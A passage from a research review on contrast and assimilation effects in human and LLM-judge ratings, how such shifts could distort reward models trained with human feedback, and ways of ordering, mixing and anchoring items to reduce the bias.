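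Adding this information lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

Every earlier score was a fail, so these drops may be a reaction to the text having failed before rather than a shift towards the earlier number itself. GPT-4.1's results on two tasks support different explanations. On a creative writing task, its scores were about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, they rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. Including earlier scores above the pass mark would help to separate the two explanations.

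A second experiment gives better evidence of direction. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 marketing messages into three categories, with or without seeing an incorrect earlier label they had chosen at random. When GPT-4.1 saw the label, its agreement with that label rose from 11% to 19%, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. On another 222 messages, which an older model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it didn't see the old label and 11% when it did.

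Warning the judge to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but on the one summary where the researchers tested the warning, the score dropped as much as before. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists three sources of bias in a judge's scores. One is the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt, which is a different answer from the one being graded.

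### What might decide the direction

The table compares the studies that provide evidence about direction.

| Study | Earlier information in the prompt | Answer | Layout | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Other documents and the model's own scores | 0 to 3 | One prompt | Mostly contrast |
| Hida and colleagues | Other papers and the model's own decisions | Yes or no | One prompt | Resembles contrast, mainly in Llama |
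| Temkit | Other items and supplied verdicts | Yes or no | Many turns | Contrast, plus a general shift to "yes" |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A score or label for the same item | 0 to 5, or three categories | One item per prompt | Assimilation to wrong labels; lower scores after failing ones |

Contrast appears with both scales and yes-or-no answers, and in both single prompts and long conversations, so neither the type of answer nor the layout seems to determine the direction of the effect. Visible verdicts alone can't explain the direction either, because all four studies include them.

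A more plausible explanation is that the effect depends on whether the earlier score is for the same item. When a judge sees only an earlier score for the text it is rating, it has no other text to compare, and the score looks like evidence about that text. In people, by contrast, selecting a number they were told to select before rating a face had almost no influence on the rating. When the prompt also contains other items, the judge can compare their quality with the target's, and this comparison seems to outweigh any influence from their scores.

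This explanation remains untested, because the studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would vary the neighbours' quality and their verdicts separately, for example by giving an excellent answer a low score, and then record whether the next score rises or falls. Xie and Alanwar's editing method could do this if researchers chose the neighbours by quality.

The evidence on direction also comes largely from older or smaller models. The threshold-priming experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2. Temkit included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the main score for each model combines all three kinds of history, and a separate breakdown by model covers only mostly-"no" histories. Without each model's results after mostly-"yes" histories, readers can't distinguish contrast from a general shift towards "yes". GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model in these studies, still changed its selections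 when Frohmann and colleagues reordered the answers, but that experiment did not test whether a better neighbouring answer raised or lowered a score.

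## How shifted ratings change what a reward model learns

No published study appears to have measured how much contrast effects in human ratings distort a reward model for chatbots. But a simple model of the rater can show which ways of organising the rating work allow the distortion to reach the reward model. The calculations below for scores and comparisons are derived from such a model, using invented values for the strength of the effect, so they can't show how large the distortion is in practice.

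### Scores given one at a time

Suppose a rater's score r depends on an answer's quality q and on the average quality b of its batch:

r = q − c(b − m)

Here m is the rater's usual standard and c is the strength of the contrast effect. If the batch is better than the rater is used to, every score in it drops by the same amount.

Take c = 0.3 and m = 6, and suppose that an old version of a chatbot writes answers of quality 5 and a new version writes answers of quality 7. If each version has its own batch, the scores are:

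- 5 − 0.3(5 − 6) = 5.3 for the old version
- 7 − 0.3(7 − 6) = 6.7 for the new version

The gap is 1.4 points instead of 2, so the contrast effect hides 30% of the improvement. If the organisers mix equal numbers of both versions in one batch, the batch average is 6 and the scores are 5 and 7. Mixing would preserve the gap at any batch average, because all the scores would shift by the same amount.

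For assimilation, c is negative. At c = −0.3, separate batches give scores of 4.7 and 7.3, so the new version seems 2.6 points better.

Separate batches can also put individual answers in the wrong order. With c = 0.3 again, an answer of quality 6.4 from the new version's batch scores 6.1, while an answer of quality 6 from the old version's batch scores 6.3. The order reverses whenever the better answer comes from the better batch and its true lead is less than 0.6 points (c times the difference between the batch averages). Developers who turn such scores into preference pairs would record the worse answer as the chosen one.

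Most real batches fall somewhere between fully sorted and perfectly mixed. In this model, a one-point difference in quality changes the score by 1 − cv points on average, where v is the share of the variance in quality that lies between batches. In the sorted example, v is 1 and each point of quality adds 0.7 points to the score. In random batches of 20 answers, v is about 1/20 and each point adds about 0.985, so random batching removes almost all of the average distortion.

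A reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the batch, so it can learn the shift only if some feature of the text correlates with the batch. This is likely when the batches come from different model versions. Suppose the new version uses headings and the old one doesn't. Among answers of equal quality, those with headings score 0.6 points lower because raters saw them alongside stronger answers. A reward model trained on these scores could learn to penalise headings, although no rater objected to them.

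Some developers of AI agents train directly on scores. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a teacher sorts clips of an agent's behaviour into levels such as "bad", "average" and "good", and a reward model learns to predict those levels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also uses ratings, but in its experiments where agents learn while ratings are being collected, the ratings are simulated from the environment's own reward. These ratings contain no contrast effect, so success with them doesn't show that the method would work on ratings that have one.

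### Comparing two answers

For language models, Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training with human feedback, reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings on the side. This protects the reward model from any shift s that affects both answers equally, because s cancels from the difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

(rA − s) − (rB − s) = rA − rB

A rater who is strict all week can therefore give the same preferences as a lenient one.

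The shift doesn't cancel out if the rater scored the two answers at different times and the developers paired them later. It may also not cancel out when the answers are about different topics. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that comparing answers to different prompts can improve labels, because such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to pick. But an excellent gardening answer might make the next gardening answer look worse without affecting one about tax law, much as interviewers showed more contrast between similar candidates.

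Even two answers to the same prompt can shift by different amounts if the rater judges the second against the first. Suppose that each answer's apparent quality falls by c times the amount by which the item just before it exceeds the rater's usual standard. Let c = 0.2, let the previous item have quality 8, and let A and B have qualities 6 and 5. The usual standard cancels from the difference, which leaves:

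- If A comes first, the rater judges A against 8 and B against 6. The gap is (6 − 5) − 0.2(8 − 6) = 0.6, and the rater prefers A 65% of the time.
- If B comes first, the rater judges B against 8 and A against 5. The gap is (6 − 5) + 0.2(8 − 5) = 1.6, and the rater prefers A 83% of the time.

Without a contrast effect, the gap would be 1 and the rater would prefer A 73% of the time. If A and B were closer, the order could determine which one the rater usually prefers. With B at 5.8, for example, the gap is −0.2 when A comes first, so the rater prefers B, the worse answer, 55% of the time.

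Averaging the gaps over both orders gives 1.1. This average is always 1 + c/2 times the true gap, whatever the quality of the previous item. A reward model trained on the choices would learn a gap slightly closer to the truth, because it fits the average of the percentages. That average is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.04.

Assimilation reverses the advantage. With c = −0.2, the gap is 1.4 when A comes first (80% prefer A) and 0.4 when B comes first (60%), and averages 0.9.

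An ordinary check for position bias could easily miss this kind of contrast. If A and B both have quality 6, the rater chooses the second answer 60% of the time after an item of quality 8, but the first answer 60% of the time after an item of quality 4. Over a session with equal numbers of good and poor items, these preferences cancel out and neither side has an advantage. The near-zero left-right bias that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a contrast effect that changes many individual choices.

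LLM judges show a similar effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest average position bias of the judges tested. Changing the order of the criteria in the judge's instructions still changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of prompts. Shifts in opposite directions cancelled out in the average but still affected individual prompts.

The derivation assumes that people read each answer once, in order. Someone who rereads both may judge A against B as well as B against A. The gap would then be (1 + c) times the true gap, or 1.2 in the example, whichever answer came first.

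### When errors average out

More data fixes the problem only if the shifts don't keep favouring the same kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about stress and fatigue, but it applies equally to contrast. Shifts that are independent and centred on the rater's stable preference act as noise, whose influence shrinks as developers collect more labels. If the shifts tend to push choices in one direction, the average stays biased however many labels are collected.

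Random noise in ratings can distort what a Bradley–Terry model learns, even with unlimited data. Suppose random shifts make a true gap of 1 between two answers look like 0 half of the time and like 2 the other half. Raters then choose the better answer 50% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, or 69% overall, which gives a fitted gap of 0.80. The model underestimates the gap but still gives the better answer the higher reward.

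Experiments with artificial errors suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and the results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though less tightly. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered labels on a seven-step scale that records which answer is better and by how much. Moving every label one step up or down at random barely changed the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test (0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels). Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered it to 0.757.

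Each label was equally likely to move one step in either direction, so the changes average out, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them a "systematic shift". No change reverses a preference either, because "slightly better" becomes at worst a tie. To imitate a lasting contrast effect, the researchers would have to move labels in the same direction for a recognisable group of answers, such as those from the newest model.

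A fixed order can produce such a one-sided error. Suppose an annotation tool always shows an expert's answer of quality 8, then the new model's answer of 6, then the old model's answer of 5. With c = 0.2, the new model's measured lead over the old one is 0.6 in every comparison, although its true lead is 1. Adding a thousand raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. If the tool randomised the order of the two models, the average measured lead would be 1.1.

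When LLM judges label training data, their preferences also depend on the order of the answers. According to *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI preference labels matched human ones 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. Always putting the new model second would therefore favour it in the training data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with a pairwise reward model's accuracy on one test changing from 75.8% to 29.6% when the order of the answers was reversed. Both results concern position preference rather than contrast, but a fixed order makes either effect systematic.

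Randomising the order of replies doesn't correct individual judgements. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that read two replies together and learned to prefer the first. On average, the part of its score that depended on order was 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. Random order balanced this preference across examples but left it in each score.

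Raters who see items in the same order also share the errors that order causes, as may have happened when crowd workers scored translations. Their scores may agree closely, and the organisers might take that agreement as a sign of accuracy. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200 who work under the same conditions. If judgements within a group correlate at only 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimates much less precise than you would expect from 1,000 raters, though it doesn't cause the bias.

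Developers don't need to remove every effect of context on ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. They distinguish this from variation with wording or presentation order, which a reward model should not learn.

### From a small error to different behaviour

Training against the reward model can enlarge a small error. Suppose 20% of comparisons happen under conditions that raise the chance of choosing one answer by 15 percentage points. Averaged over all comparisons, the chance rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that this adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two answers' rewards.

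During reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, a reward error of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by

exp(Δr/λ)

With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3. If the model chose only between two answers that should have been equally likely, it would then give one 77% of the time and the other 23%. The effect is smaller with a stronger penalty, and real training may stop well short of the ideal solution.

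*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for raters who favour answers that agree with the user. According to the paper, the problem starts in the learned reward, and optimisation can then amplify it. The equivalent question for contrast effects is whether the shifted ratings consistently favour answers with some recognisable property.

Under this formula, two kinds of error matter least. An error that adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves their relative odds unchanged. An error that multiplies every reward difference by the same number, such as the 1.1 from averaging both orders, has the same effect as slightly weakening the penalty, which developers tune anyway. Errors that favour some answers to a prompt over others are harder to fix, because no single setting compensates for them.

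### Where real pipelines create batches

Developers often collect preference data in rounds, with a better model in each. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators worked in weekly batches, writing prompts and choosing between answers to each from two variants of the model. Before each new round of tuning, the developers collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the answers change. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Bai and colleagues (2022) also updated their models about once a week during data collection.

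*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of data collection and training. Annotators compared answers from two different models and could then improve the one they preferred, so some prompts have three ranked answers. In each round, the developers trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far.

If the annotators had scored answers one at a time, this schedule would have sorted the batches by model version. With c = 0.3 and m = 6, five rounds with average qualities of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 would score 4.6, 5.3, 6, 6.7 and 7.4 on average, so a four-point improvement in quality would raise the scores by only 2.8 points. Months of reading better answers might also raise the rater's standard, which would push c towards 1. At c = 1, every round would get an average score of 6.

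Comparisons within a round largely avoid this, because a shift common to both answers cancels. In the model where each answer shifts according to the item before it, the order effect also doesn't grow from round to round, because the previous item improves along with the answers being compared. Pooling six rounds of comparisons is therefore much safer than pooling six rounds of scores.

When prompts are sorted by difficulty, each answer in a batch of hard prompts would get too high a score, because answers to hard prompts tend to be worse and each is rated alongside other weak ones. If all the answers to a prompt are in the same batch, their order stays correct and training still favours the better answer. The error matters if developers compare average scores between easy and hard prompts, or keep only answers above a fixed score. The developers of Llama 3 made the prompts more complex as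 the model improved. This may have slowed the rise in answer quality, and a change in average scores would partly reflect the change in prompts.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels reflect instructions, time pressure and cultural context. Lambert calls the collection and processing of such data the most opaque part of current post-training, so it is hard to know how companies order the items that raters see.

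Some teams have people judge more than two answers at once. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators who compared several answers on a five-point scale, and InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine. With c = 0.2, suppose someone reads answers of quality 8, 6, 4 and 5.8 in that order, after an item that matched their usual standard of 6. The apparent qualities are 8, 5.6, 4 and 6.2. The last answer moves ahead of the second because it followed the weakest one, so one of the six pairs is ranked in the wrong order.

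The pairs from one ranking also share errors. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a shift in one answer's apparent quality can affect the eight pairs that include it. Treating all 36 as independent judgements would overstate the evidence. Annotators who can see all the answers may reread them and correct some of these errors.

For Seed1.5-VL, annotators used the latest reward model's ranking of the answers as initial guidance. If the model had already learned an error from shifted ratings, its ranking could have led annotators to repeat that error in the next round of data. The technical report doesn't say whether this happened, and annotators may have corrected the ranking.

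Collecting more labels where the reward model is unsure could make contrast effects more common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) selected new examples that resembled cases where the reward model made mistakes or had low confidence. These examples are useful for training, but many are probably close comparisons, which a shift in ratings affects most. A shift of 0.4 in log-odds changes a 50% preference to 60%, but changes a 95% preference by only about two points.

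### Reward models that allow for context

Several recent methods drop the assumption that each answer has one fixed value for the rater, but the context they model rarely includes the previous item in the session. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that people judge a decision by how far it falls short of the best alternative they can imagine. Someone judging the steps of a solution may therefore prefer a safe step over a risky one that happened to work. Under this account, raters compare a decision with other ways the task could have gone, not with the last answer they read.

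*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) adds a learned reference point, an idea from behavioural economics, to preference training. This reference point can depend on the prompt but not on the rater's recent history, so two raters who had seen different earlier answers would share the same reference point for a prompt.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework comes closer, because it lets the reward depend on the rater's state during the judgement. If it does, a standard reward model learns from a mixture of preferences formed in different states. Treating the last few items the rater saw as the state would give a model of contrast, but developers would need to record those items.

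The wording of the question can also change the learned reward function. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), wording that directed people towards one way of evaluating behaviour led to near-optimal results more often than the control wording. Wording meant to encourage judgements based on regret did not consistently help. The experiments did not test contrast effects, because they didn't vary the items people saw beforehand.

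The set of answers being compared can also change what a model learns, even when no individual judgement has shifted. In simulations for *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on comparisons between two answers almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. Adding a third answer to the data made it produce the other of the original two almost every time. The reversal came from the way training combined different people's preferences. If rewards change after a developer adds strong answers to a dataset, the developer therefore can't assume that contrast effects are the cause.

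### Agents trained on shrinking rewards

The only direct attempt to simulate the consequences for training comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who had found contrast in people's ratings of Atari agents. They simulated a trainer who becomes harder to please as the agent improves:

simulated reward = L(C) × game reward

C is the agent's highest score so far. L starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as C rises, either linearly or exponentially. The trainer updated L at every new record, every two million steps, or once halfway through training. Each agent trained for ten million steps, and Ramesh and colleagues recorded its average real score over the last million.

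| Game | Normal rewards | Linear, once halfway | Linear, every record | Exponential, once halfway | Exponential, every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −20.3 | 4.1 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 3.4 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 527.5 | 121.9 | 239.7 |

In the worst case, the Breakout score fell from 24.2 to 0.3. But a mild reduction seemed to help. With one linear change halfway through training, all four agents did better than with normal rewards, and the Beam Rider agent's score rose from 489 to 989. With linear changes every two million steps, it reached 1,107.

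Exponential shrinking lowered the score in every game and at every update frequency, but linear shrinking raised it in seven of twelve cases. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that more frequent changes and steeper reductions both do more damage, but neither pattern always holds. In Beam Rider, exponential shrinking did more harm when applied once than at every record. In Pong, linear shrinking at every record did more harm than exponential shrinking. The paper gives one average for each condition and no measure of variation between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

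Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best, so the harm must come from how the agent learns. Very small rewards give it little to learn from, and rewards that keep changing can mislead it. The agents used a method in which one component chooses actions and another predicts future reward. After a cut in rewards, a good action may earn less than predicted, and the agent may become less likely to repeat it until the predictions adjust. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a general problem, because standard methods are designed for a fixed reward function, while training on human feedback updates it periodically.

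Shrinking rewards only roughly approximate the contrast effect people showed in the trials, where ratings shifted in both directions. The simulated trainer never becomes more generous after a poor game, because L depends on the highest score ever reached. A real trainer who has just watched a bad game might overrate the next one, and overrating and underrating could partly cancel.

The simulation also changes the reward for individual actions during play, whereas the workers gave each game a single rating. Subtracting half a point from a rating is different from multiplying every reward by a number near zero. Ramesh and colleagues didn't base the speed of the reduction on the size of the shift in their trials, so the 99% loss doesn't estimate how those workers' ratings would affect an agent. Pong differs further because it includes penalties, which the simulated trainer increased as the agent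 improved.

The idea has some basis in observed behaviour, since Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which users gave an agent less reward as it improved. But people may do this deliberately. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes gradually reducing praise for a learned action as a useful teaching strategy, because the trainer doesn't have to keep rewarding it. This declining feedback would mislead a learning method that treats it as a fixed reward, but a method that treats it as a comment on recent improvement could use it properly.

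Training on real comparisons has not generally led to such collapses. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared short clips 5,500 times for each Atari game. On most of the seven games, agents trained on these comparisons did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of artificial labels based on the true score. The Q*bert agent didn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers didn't measure contrast and ran the human version only once per game, but any contrast was evidently too weak to stop most of the agents from learning.

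## Ways of presenting outputs that reduce the bias

When all raters see the items in the same order, their scores can shift the same way, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the shift. Organisers can prevent much of it by choosing which items each rater sees and in what order. Most of these measures require few resources, but researchers have tested few of them directly, so the support for several comes from arithmetic or from studies of other kinds of rating.

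### A separate order for every rater

Shuffling the items separately for each rater turns a shared bias into random noise. The same answer may follow an excellent one for one rater and a poor one for another, so the shifts tend to cancel in the average.

Suppose the preceding items typically move an item's score up or down by 0.3 points. If 15 raters share one order, the item's average score is off by about 0.3 points. If each rater sees a different order, the typical error falls to 0.3/√15, or about 0.08. With three raters per item it is about 0.17, so scores for individual items stay noisy even when each system's average over many items is accurate.

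Mathur and colleagues recommend separate orders but did not test them. They also point out that a fixed order could be used to manipulate scores. Scores in their data moved towards the previous translation's score, so someone could lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad one.

A clip's ratings can depend heavily on where it comes in a single viewing order. In *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, Pinson and Wolf split 20 viewers into two groups and showed each group the clips in a different order. In one order, a clip from a VHS tape came near the start, before any studio-quality video, and several viewers rated it as perfect. In the other order, the clip came later, and its ratings were closer to those from an earlier experiment.

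For the 20 clips taken from that experiment, the new ratings typically differed from the old ones by 12.4 points out of 100 in the first order and by 8.0 in the second. Without the five VHS clips, the difference in the first order fell to 6.4. Pinson and Wolf conclude that each viewer should ideally see the clips in a unique order.

Current software can show each rater the outputs in a different order with almost no extra work. Paragraphs from one document have to stay in sequence, but the organisers can still shuffle the documents.

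### Mixed batches and balanced orders

Shuffling doesn't help if one rater gets only the new model's answers and another gets only the old model's. Including answers from every system in each batch solves this, because all the scores then shift together.

Random draws only roughly balance the systems in a batch. If a batch of 20 answers is drawn at random from four systems, each system contributes five on average, but three or seven would not be unusual. Drawing exactly five from each removes this variation, but the benefit is small. If one system is two points better than the rest, two extra answers from it raise the batch average by 0.2 points, and at a contrast strength of 0.3 every score falls by 0.06 points. Most of the gain comes from not sorting the batches by system.

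Mixing requires the organisers to have all the systems' outputs before they start, and to have some old outputs rated again when they add a new system. Every score also still depends on which systems are in the study, as the speech tests with narrower ranges showed. That finding directly supports part of the case for mixing, but the benefit for AI answers is an inference.

If a rater scores several answers to the same prompt in a row, the organisers can go further and balance which system follows which. The square below does this for four systems, A to D. Each row gives the order in which one rater sees the systems' answers.

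| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each system appears once in each position, and each follows every other system exactly once. For example, B follows A in the first order, D in the third and C in the fourth.

The obvious alternative is to rotate the letters: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. This also puts each system once in each place, but B then follows A three times and never follows C or D. Suppose the systems have qualities of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the rater's usual standard is 6, and each answer loses 0.2 points for every point by which the one before it exceeds that standard. The first answer in each row has no predecessor. In the rotated orders, the average scores are:

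- A: 8.3
- B: 5.7
- C: 6.0
- D: 4.0

C beats B by 0.3 points although they are equally good, because B always follows the best system, which lowers its score. In the balanced square the averages are 8.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 3.9, so B and C tie. The gap between A and D grows from 4 points to 4.2 because a system can't follow itself, so the best one has slightly worse predecessors than the others. All the gaps grow by the same 5%, so the ranking doesn't change.

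A balanced Latin square balances only which system comes immediately before, so an item two places back can still affect the score. It also balances systems rather than individual answers. If system A writes a terrible answer to one prompt, a rater who reads system B's answer next may score it too generously. With four systems, using all four orders for every prompt spreads this effect evenly across the other systems, but it requires four raters per prompt. An odd number of systems generally needs two squares, so five systems need ten orders. The case for the square is based on this arithmetic, not on a trial with AI outputs.

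### Anchor items and hidden references

Balancing the order of items protects comparisons within a study, but it doesn't stop raters' use of the whole scale from shifting between sessions or studies. To prevent that, the organisers need some items whose quality they already know.

Tests of audio equipment and software often use a format called MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". Listeners compare several versions of one recording, including the undamaged original (the reference) and a deliberately degraded copy (the anchor), without being told which is which. These two versions give all listeners a similar top and bottom for the scale. For television, the ITU's international standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) has a section on anchoring and the range of conditions, and an annex on contextual effects.

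Pinson and Wolf included the original video as a hidden reference, which viewers rated without knowing what it was. The researchers then subtracted each viewer's rating of the original from that viewer's rating of the degraded version. In a chatbot study, a generous rater might give the chatbot's answer a 6 and an expert's answer to the same prompt a 7, while a strict rater gives them a 4 and a 5. Subtracting the expert's score gives −1 for both raters.

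Subtracting the reference brought the ratings closer to those from earlier experiments, raising the squared correlation between old and new ratings by 0.05 on average. This directly tests agreement between experiments, but not contrast itself.

Subtracting the reference's score from the answer's removes only the shift that the two ratings share. If the answer followed a poor item and the reference followed an excellent one, the two shifts add up instead of cancelling. The second rating also adds random error. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the difference is about 1.4 times as noisy as a single score. An excellent reference can also make the next item look worse.

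Hidden references also can't replace a good mix of items, since the other samples still influenced scores in speech tests with fixed reference recordings.

Including known items leaves fewer ratings for new outputs. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, each batch of 100 contained 70 ordinary translations, 10 by human experts, 10 deliberately damaged copies and 10 repeats. The organisers used the extra items to find careless workers, but the repeats could also help detect sequence effects. Each repeated text appears twice with different neighbours, so if these texts consistently scored differently after good translations than after poor ones, that would be a sign of a sequence effect.

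Including two anchors (items whose scores are already known) in every 40 items is enough to show whether a rater's scale has moved a lot, and takes up 5% of the ratings. Raters may recognise an anchor that returns in every session, so it is safer to rotate several of similar quality.

### Practice items and clearer scales

Practice items show raters the range before their scores count. They should reduce the early caution that calibration predicts, and perhaps the larger errors that Toker and colleagues found in the first five reviews. But the viewers who rated the VHS clip as perfect had seen studio-quality video in a training session. Practice evidently doesn't always set the top of the scale, so it is better to combine it with separate orders than to rely on it alone.

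Practice items are also part of the context in which raters judge later answers. One very bad example might make every later answer look good by comparison. All raters should therefore practise on the same items, which should cover roughly the same range of quality as the real ones. This takes each rater a few minutes, and the organisers discard the practice scores.

Clearer scales may also help. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for a common method of rating translations, in which people mark the errors and then give a score out of 100. The new instructions described what each band of scores means. For example, a translation scoring 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision. They also allowed only multiples of five and added a six-step tutorial.

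When annotators saw one translation at a time, two people's scores for the same text differed by an average of 15.9 points under the old instructions and 13.4 under the new ones. The work took about 11% longer under the new instructions. The team made all the changes at once, so we don't know how much the tutorial contributed. They also measured agreement between annotators rather than contrast effects, so we can only infer that the changes reduce those effects.

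### Longer gaps between items

Radbruch and Schiprowski found less contrast when interviews were further apart. Nobody assigned those gaps at random, but the pattern suggests that waiting helps.

Much shorter gaps might be enough for simple judgements. Pinson and Wolf had viewers rate picture quality continuously with a slider, and compared two groups who saw the same clips in different orders. Earlier footage helped explain the differences between the groups' ratings only if they had seen it within about the last 14 seconds. But the instructions encouraged viewers to react to rapid changes, and a person who has spent five minutes on a chatbot's answer will probably remember it for longer than 14 seconds.

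Paying people to wait an hour between answers is impractical. A cheaper option is to spread the answers to one prompt over different days, so that consecutive answers concern different topics. This would probably weaken the contrast effect, as dissimilarity between candidates did in the interviews. However, raters would have to reread the prompt for every answer and would lose the advantages of direct comparison.

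### Scores, side-by-side displays and pairwise choices

Raters who see one output at a time compare it with earlier ones from memory. Showing the alternatives together makes the comparison explicit and the same for everyone who sees that screen. Video researchers have studied both methods for decades, under the names "single stimulus" and "double stimulus".

Speranza, Martin and Renaud (2003), in *Subjective quality assessment and the effect of context*, measured context effects in two formats that use pairs of clips. In one, viewers rate both the original and the degraded version, and in the other they rate the difference directly. The researchers looked for the two influences in Parducci's theory: the range of qualities in the test and how the clips cluster within that range.

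Clustering had no effect on experts or non-experts, whether they rated both clips or the difference between them. The range had a marginal effect on non-experts who rated both clips and a very small effect on experts who rated the difference. This is direct evidence that context has little effect on ratings of pairs, but the experiments did not include a single-clip format for comparison.

Pinson and Wolf compared the formats by taking clips from six earlier experiments, five of which had used pairs, and having new viewers rate them one at a time, with hidden references. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.94 overall, which suggests that rating clips one at a time can give nearly the same results.

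However, the researchers first rescaled each earlier experiment's scores to match the new experiment's. If an experiment's mix of clips had raised or stretched all its scores, the rescaling would have hidden that change. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that single ratings are as resistant to context as paired comparisons.

Viewers who rate both clips in a pair sometimes enter the two scores the wrong way round. For one video in an earlier test, most viewers rated the original about 77 points better than the degraded version, but one viewer rated the original 75 points worse.

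Research also hasn't settled whether a visible reference works better than a hidden one. *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports that earlier research found ratings of 3D graphics in virtual reality more accurate with a visible reference, but that results for 360-degree video were mixed.

#### Translations one at a time and together

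Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared three formats for evaluating the same translations in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three professional translators marked errors in each translation separately, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking errors.

Translators agreed more often on which of two translations was better when they marked errors with the two side by side. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. When they simply chose the better translation, agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs.

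The largest gain was in consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, an annotator marked it the same way 27% of the time when rating them separately and 68% of the time when rating them side by side. Consistency also rose to 47% for pairs of translations that had not appeared together. The annotators may have developed steadier standards, but they did the separate ratings in 2023 and the side-by-side ratings in 2024, so experience could explain part of the improvement.

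All three formats ranked the Chinese-to-English systems the same way within each pair. For English to German, simple choices reversed the order of one pair, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. They also produced the most ties (16% to 19%), and they can't show whether both translations are good or both are bad.

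One system in this study appeared beside two different partners, and its score hardly changed (−0.29 and −0.31 on a standardised scale). The partners were about equally good, so the two scores would probably have been similar even if contrast affected the ratings.

Zouhar and colleagues provide a better test. Professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations from ten sources, one of them human, and saw one to four translations on the screen at a time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

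| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Points between two annotators' scores | Points between one annotator's two scores | Points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weakest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 16.5 |

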